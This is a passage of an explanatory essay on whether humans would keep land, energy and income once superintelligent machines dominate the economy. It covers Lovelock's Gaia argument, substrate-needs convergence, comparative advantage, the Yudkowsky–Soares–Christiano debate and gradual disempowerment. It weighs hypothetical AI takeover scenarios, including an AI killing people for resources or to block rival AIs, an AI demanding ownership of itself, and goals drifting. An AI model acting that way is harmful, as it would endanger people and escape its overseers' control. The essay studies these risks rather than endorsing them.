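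Over longer periods, extra demand can also help other customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. Data centres have also financed new supply. In 2024 the power company Constellation decided to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island after Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years. Other customers benefit from that deal mainly because Microsoft takes less power from existing plants.

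A new data centre raises local electricity prices while generation is fixed, but may lower them once its payments have helped to build more power plants and lines. The outcome depends on who pays for the new equipment and how quickly it is built. Rules like Ireland's, which require new data centres to provide generating capacity, shift more of the cost to the data centres.

These disputes are among people, since companies own the data centres and mostly serve human customers. They show how competition for electricity works, but not how a superintelligence would behave if it were competing.

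### Lovelock's case for a shared need

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, thought that machines would need the living world. According to his hypothesis, living things and their surroundings act together as a system that keeps the Earth habitable. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an adaptation from his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicts electronic beings that will become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, though he means beings made entirely of engineered materials. His argument goes roughly like this:

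1. The Sun is getting hotter, and living things keep the Earth cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
2. Electronic life could not survive on an overheated Earth.
3. It would therefore need to keep the Earth cool.
4. It would therefore preserve people and the rest of the living world.

The first premise is right about the distant past and future. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock points to chalk cliffs, which consist of shells that tiny sea creatures made from carbon once in the air. He writes that if all the carbon dioxide in such rocks returned to the air, the Earth would be a hot, dead planet like Venus.

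But living things remove carbon dioxide far too slowly to protect people from the heat of a fast-growing machine economy. The Sun brightens by only about 1% every 100 million years, so it would take some 600 million years to reach the 6% increase at which a single-column climate model predicts a runaway greenhouse. An economy that doubled its energy use every year could release as much extra heat in nine years.

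For the second premise, Lovelock gives a limit of 47 °C. He argues that above that average temperature, an ocean planet would warm irreversibly until it resembled Venus, passing through a stage of steam so hot and dense that rock dissolves in it. No ordinary computer would survive that. But 47 °C is where he thinks the planet becomes unstable, not where chips fail. He bases the figure partly on evidence of what people can endure, including wartime experiments in which he and a colleague burned their own skin with hot copper rods.

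Lovelock thinks the Earth is very unlikely to reach such an average temperature in the foreseeable future, though he suggests that 30 °C might be a tipping point. He worries that an asteroid or a giant volcano could disable the natural cooling when the Earth is already warm. Machines on Earth would therefore have a reason to prevent a runaway greenhouse, but short of that they could tolerate far more warming than people could. The danger would also matter less to them if they could move into space.

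The fourth premise is the weakest. Machines that wanted a cool planet could use sunshades, reflective particles or their own equipment for removing carbon dioxide instead of relying on living things. If living things took fewer resources and were more reliable, machines would have to keep the climate within limits that plants and plankton can survive, which are tighter than their own. That would strengthen Lovelock's argument considerably. But the machines would need forests and oceans rather than people, whose industries now add carbon dioxide to the air.

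In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interview, Lovelock says that people serve the planet more through their intelligence than through their metabolism, and that self-interest will oblige cyborgs to join people in keeping it cool. But machines far more intelligent than people would soon have little need for their help. In Nautilus' extract, Lovelock says that cyborgs will need people and the organic world "initially at least", and imagines them later exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. So even if all his premises hold, his argument gives cyborgs a reason to protect people only during a transition, and very few people may be left free.

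### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up his ideas, draw the opposite conclusion. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents it as a claim that self-sufficient machinery compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. The full chain in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* has nine steps, which come down to these:

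1. No system can sense, predict and control all its effects on the world.
2. Machinery that learns, repairs itself and makes copies will therefore change in ways it can't foresee.
3. Some changes will help parts of the system survive and spread, and selection will favour them.
4. The control needed to stop this exceeds the control that any system can have.
5. Machines need conditions that are incompatible with biological life, and they have a competitive advantage.
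6. They will therefore eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals their designers gave them.

The argument doesn't require any AI to want this outcome. In a discussion of his post *The Control Problem*, Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers, which no dinosaur planned. An AI could also begin with entirely friendly goals and lose them.

Humans and AI need more compatible physical conditions than is sometimes claimed. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a summary of Landry's work, contrasts carbon chemistry, which generally happens between −100 and 500 °C, with silicon-based chemistry at 500 to 3,000 °C. Silicon melts above 1,400 °C, but a furnace can hold that temperature while people work at 20 °C in the next room. Finished computers run best in cool, clean, dry air, which also suits people. The greater danger is that machines could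 tolerate a climate that would kill people, even if they don't need one.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out the proof of its most important step, the one about control, and claims only that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked in the comments for a link to the proof, the reply was that readers would first have to understand the overall argument, which had taken other researchers several long conversations.

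Another commenter objected that errors don't have to accumulate, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and safety margins, and a superintelligence should be better at this. A defender pointed to the door panel that came off a Boeing airliner in flight, despite inspections meant to prevent such failures. That example shows that control sometimes fails, but not that failures must build up until a system is lost. After the accident, regulators grounded similar aircraft, and airlines found and tightened loose bolts on others.

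Stored goals, at least, are easy to protect from random damage. Suppose a system keeps five copies of the file that defines its goals, checks them daily and repairs any damaged copy by majority vote. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage each day, the chance that at least three fail together is about

10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷ a day

On average, that would happen once in about 270 trillion years. Ellen accepts that error correction works well for stored data, but doubts it works for an automated economy that keeps learning and rebuilding itself. A perfectly preserved goal could still produce harmful behaviour if the system misjudged its effects on the world. Damage to the copies might not be independent, since one attacker could alter all five.

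But an AI could keep people alive without predicting everything. It could measure temperature, oxygen and known poisons, and shut down factories when any of them approached a dangerous level. *On the possibility of impossibility* considers this objection and answers mainly that people would have nothing of economic value to offer in return, so the AI would have no reason to protect them. This reply changes the argument, which was supposed to hold even for an AI whose designers had made it care about people. Such an AI would not need payment. A commenter named Linda similarly complained that the summary merely restates the problem of making an AI care.

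Landry replied to her that two agents' goals can stay aligned only as far as they share a metabolism, meaning how they take in and use energy. A shared metabolism can make two species want the same climate, but it also makes them want the same food. According to the summary, carbon-based machines would still compete with people for resources, and humans outcompeted chimpanzees despite their similar bodies.

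According to the summary, people could also survive only behind a barrier that never failed, because a single machine that got through could multiply until it consumed everything. Whether one leak would be fatal depends on how quickly someone noticed it. If one escaped machine and its copies doubled in number every year, a patrol that found them after five years would face 32. If they doubled every 16 days, it would face about seven million after one year. Machines that copied themselves that fast would require very close monitoring, but a leak would still not necessarily be fatal.

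A critic in the discussion of *The Control Problem* suggested that machines could leave the Earth alone and use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that an invasive species doesn't decide as a group to move to another island, and that those that stayed would be enough to destroy the biosphere. He is right that a few machines could do this if nothing stopped them. But the critic pointed out that societies can restrain themselves for generations, as India's Hindu majority has done by refusing to eat cows. Ellen thought such examples missed essential parts of the argument. They are weak evidence about machines, but he and Landry still have to show why no AI civilisation could police its own members.

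Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. His reasons, such as how fast machines can copy software and build hardware, don't yield a specific figure. If the process took 500 years, an AI that cared about people would have centuries to notice it. One commenter suggested that such an AI would foresee the danger and shut itself down before its goals changed. A defender of the argument replied that the AI might have other goals by then, or might conclude that protecting people was impossible and stop trying.

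*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* makes one point that doesn't depend on the disputed step about control. Humans who poison their surroundings eventually harm themselves, which gives them a reason to stop. Machines on a different substrate might escape most of that harm. Rules or goals that protected people would then have to work without the feedback that now helps restrain human industry.

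## Whether trade or abundance would leave humans their share

Even if machines stopped needing people and could tolerate damage that people couldn't survive, people might still keep enough land and energy to live on. Machines might get more from people by trading with them than by taking what they have. Or the solar system might hold so much energy that the small amount people use wouldn't be worth taking.

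### Comparative advantage

The case for trade rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours alone | Total hours with trade |
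|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But for every ten hot dogs it makes, Freedonia gives up the 22 buns it could have made in the time, whereas Sylvania gives up only 15. Freedonia therefore makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries still end up with 30 of each, and both work fewer hours.

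The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies the principle of comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but argues that people could still find work. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because he earns more by spending his time on deals.

AI is limited by computing power rather than time. The full essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Smith reposted in 2026, supposes that a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. The owner of the computing power would still use it for engineering and leave the patients to the human, because engineering produces more value. Smith adds that people in a society made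 very rich by AI might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

Smith says only that this outcome is possible. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. He also assumes that people own the AI, so its profits go to them, and he worries that AI might demand ownership of itself.

### Whether the wage would be enough to live on

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or how the gains are divided. In Smith's example, the human doctor keeps her patients because computing can earn $2,000 an hour in engineering. If the owners of computing could add more for much less than that, they would do so until it filled the best engineering jobs, and then use it for medicine.

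Competition would eventually push the price of computing towards the cost of making and running it. A $300,000 server that can run 30 brain-equivalents for five years, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs this much per brain-equivalent for each hour:

$300,000 / (30 × 5 × 8,760) + 0.4 × $0.08 ≈ $0.26

If AI could do desk work equally well for about $0.25 an hour, no employer would pay a person more than that. A desk worker would earn about $2 for an eight-hour day, less than the World Bank's $3-a-day line for extreme poverty. Manual workers could charge more, because a $30,000 robot that lasts 5,000 hours costs $6 an hour. Automation would make many goods cheaper, so $2 might buy more than it does now.

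Some customers will always prefer to have a human do the work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples, but adds that people also still keep horses for pleasure, though far fewer than they kept before the car. There may not be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

Smith answers the claim that AI will become too cheap by arguing that demand for AI rises as it makes society richer, so using it for a low-value job always means giving up something better. He is right that this opportunity cost never falls to zero, but it can't stay far above the cost of making more computing unless something limits supply. Smith suggests that the cost of chip fabs will limit it, because that cost has doubled about every four years. But each new generation of fabs has produced so much more computing that computing itself has become cheaper.

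His argument is therefore strongest while chips are scarce, as they are now, and weakest in an economy that can build fabs as quickly as anything else. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman similarly objects that the model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations so different from those it was designed for.

Smith himself cites an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. Until then, machines make human work more valuable. Rising wages during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that wages will stay high afterward.

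### The land that feeds one person

Cars replaced most horses, even though horses were good at pulling things. Smith explains that keeping horses took city land and people's time that could have been used for other things. He thinks people and AI would compete for energy in the same way, and that if making more computing required only energy, starving people could make economic sense.

The world's cropland gives a sense of how uneven that competition could be. Crops cover about 15 million square kilometres, or roughly 2,000 square metres per person. Covered with Binder's solar film, that plot would deliver

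2,000 m² × 40 W/m² = 80 kW

The land that feeds one person could instead generate 80 kilowatts, enough to run 200 brain-equivalents at 400 watts each. Running continuously, they would work as many hours as 840 full-time employees. If land went to whoever could earn the most from it, the plot would keep growing food only if that one person's labour were worth more than the labour of all 200 brain-equivalents.

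Growing food in factories, at about 1 kW of electricity per person, would narrow the gap but not close it, because the same kilowatt could run two and a half brain-equivalents. If chips improved until a brain-equivalent needed only 2 watts, a kilowatt could run 500.

The comparison leaves out most of the cost of using the land for AI. Running 200 brain-equivalents takes about seven servers, which cost $2 million, while a plot of that size costs only a few thousand dollars in much of the United States. Chips are therefore a much tighter limit than land today. The panels, batteries and robots add to the cost. Governments can also reserve land for farming or tax its other uses.

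Ownership matters even more. Because the plot's electricity could be worth about 40 times as much as its wheat, a tenant farmer might lose the land to a solar company. An owner could get richer by renting the land out and could buy food with the money, but most people own no farmland.

Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, by taxing AI's owners or limiting AI's use of resources. In his 2026 introduction, he recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. Such laws are a reasonable safeguard while governments can enforce them, but people's living standards would then depend on the law as well as on trade.

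### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and finding leaks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria and would work for about $5 of sugar a day. She argues that humans can't hire ants because nobody can explain the job to an ant or make a deal with it.

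Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails because AI can communicate with people. She also points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of removing it. But she concedes that ants can do things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can.

Being able to communicate makes a deal between people and an AI possible, but it doesn't determine how much people would get. If all they can offer is to move out of the way, a purely selfish AI would pay them at most what it would cost to remove them by force. That could be a lot early on, while people still have armies and control power plants, and very little later. The trade argument therefore assumes either that people own some of the machines or that they still have something the machines' owners can't get more cheaply elsewhere.

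### Sparing the Earth's sunlight

The argument from abundance doesn't depend on people being useful. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the builders of a Dyson swarm could leave a gap for that light and lose almost no energy. Some people who want AI development to speed up conclude from this that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone.

Without the gap, the Earth would not necessarily freeze. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit would have to radiate the energy it used back out as heat, so the planet could receive about as much energy as before. But that energy would arrive as infrared radiation, which crops can't use to grow.

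Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because the amount was small, unless it wanted to. Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, yet Arnault won't send $77 to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky also argues that trade wouldn't help, because people couldn't use that sunlight to make anything a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light.

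A commenter on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post estimated that Bernard Arnault had given about $100 million to charity. As a fraction of his fortune, that is over a million times larger than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, but it comes to only about a cent for each person alive. A rich agent may be generous and still give to causes other than humans.

Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare people if it doesn't care about them at all. An AI that does care wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them, since all human bodies together run on only about 0.8 TW. The abundance argument assumes that AI systems control the machines and that nobody can make them share, so humans' share depends entirely on whether those systems care about people and how much.

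### How little concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares similarly argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would use them and their surroundings as raw material, and might also kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting nature and on many stranger causes. If an AI's goals were even slightly mixed in the same way, a faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain from killing them.

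By Soares's own figures, some of the gains are small. He recalls, without having checked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. If so, burning the living world for fuel would give a one-time head start of about ten days. Guarding against a rival AI would also take very little of a Dyson swarm's energy. Assigning ten brain-equivalents to watch each person would use 32 TW, less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output.

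Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought war between AI systems, the violence of the takeover itself and an AI preference that conflicted with human survival were each a more likely cause than indifference. Yudkowsky's readers noted that Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano almost completely.

Soares replied that he was arguing only about an indifferent AI. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans. But it might then replace humans with an improved version, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

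Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence. Human behaviour gives some support to both, since people pay to protect a few species they have no use for and destroy the habitats of many others. Even if Christiano is right that a little concern is likely, it would leave humans a share only if it were concern for living people as they are.

An AI that cared about humans would also have to care enough to provide what they need to live. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI that would pay $1 to save a person's life in an economy where air and food cost more than $1. Making everyone's food in factories would take 8 TW, which is about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output but more than two-fifths of the world's present energy supply. The same degree of concern might therefore be more than enough to keep people fed once the Dyson swarm exists, but far too little before then.

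### Why the early years matter most

Machines would build nearly all their first factories and power plants on Earth, before they could capture the Sun's full output, so holding back on Earth would slow everything that came later. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet liveable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

The waste heat limit gives a rough check on Christiano's guess. Stopping at Freitas's 1 PW instead of 6 PW means giving up 2.6 doublings. If the machine economy doubled every 16 days, it would lose six weeks of growth, which is close to his guess. If it doubled every year, it would lose two and a half years of growth, unless the machines could already expand as fast in space.

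How much a delay matters depends on patience and competition. The table shows what one month would cost.

| Situation | Loss from one month's delay |
|---|---|
| A patient AI planning over the present age of the universe | One part in 166 billion of that time |
| An AI that values each year half as much as the year before | 6% of the value of its future |
| An AI whose rival doubles its industry every year | Its industry stays 6% smaller than the rival's |
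| An AI whose rival doubles its industry every 16 days | Its industry stays 73% smaller than the rival's |

A patient AI with no rivals would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, but an AI in an industrial race could lose a war by doing so. Redwood Research lists impatience and uncoordinated competition among the conditions that could make keeping people alive a large sacrifice. But it notes that very impatient AIs would also gain less from a takeover, since the rewards might be worth much less to them by the time it was over, and that they would be more willing to make a deal.

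John Clark Levin expects that a takeover would either kill relatively few people or cause extinction, with little in between. People would fight back, he argues, so an AI that killed billions but spared the rest would have to care enough about humans to choose a harder, non-lethal way of defeating the survivors, but not enough to avoid the billions of deaths. That would be an oddly precise level of concern for a single AI. A mixed outcome is easier to imagine if several AIs with different goals were competing.

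Violence also has drawbacks. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, argued that an AI that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance and break laws, and would show other AIs that it couldn't be trusted. He noted that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has little to gain by it. A critic replied that with advanced nanotechnology, killing people would take practically no effort. Barnett answered that even a small drawback could outweigh a small benefit.

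His argument works best if many AIs have roughly equal power and enforce rules that also protect people. But AIs could keep their promises to one another while treating people as outsiders. A single AI that had defeated all its rivals would have no reason to protect its reputation, unless it expected to meet others later.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their share without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. If AI did the work, the institutions could drift away from human interests in steps like these:

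- Companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind.
- Governments come to rely on revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, so they have less reason to keep workers content.
- Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
- People eventually lack the money and influence to reverse the process.

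Competition between AI owners could displace everyone else even if every AI obeyed its owner and none sought power.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue and don't depend on their citizens' labour. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about the last two, where incomes are well above the world average and oil money pays for public services. But Saudi and Omani citizens have little power to replace their rulers. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained rich and democratic. The comparison therefore supports the paper's advice to tax AI before governments stop needing their citizens.

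People in an AI-run economy could be comfortable but powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Relying on AI or temporarily handing over decisions isn't enough to qualify.

### Votes, property and aligned AI

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains, especially to workers who lose their jobs. A 0.1% tax on an economy a thousand times the size of today's would raise as much as the whole world now produces. Redistribution would work only if elected governments could still collect the tax from whoever controls the machines.

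Property rights could protect people even if they no longer earned wages. Suppose people owned today's economy and spent all their income, while a separate machine economy started at the same size and doubled every year. After ten years, people would own only about a thousandth of the total, but they would have as much as before. They would have trouble only if they had to buy something whose price the machine economy had driven up, such as land. People who already owned their homes and some farmland would be much safer than people who rented.

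Those rights would also have to survive the change in who held power. Courts can protect a weak owner because police enforce their rulings. If machines did the policing, that protection would depend on whom the machines obeyed. Aligned AI could help by enforcing the law impartially and giving every citizen advice as good as a large company gets. But an AI aligned only with its owner would help that owner lobby against taxes or buy up land. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual AI systems is not enough, and they also call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

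Whether humans keep their share depends largely on whether they act while institutions still need them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption. People who still control chip supplies, permits and public budgets can interrupt this progress, but competition gives each country a reason to leave that to the others.
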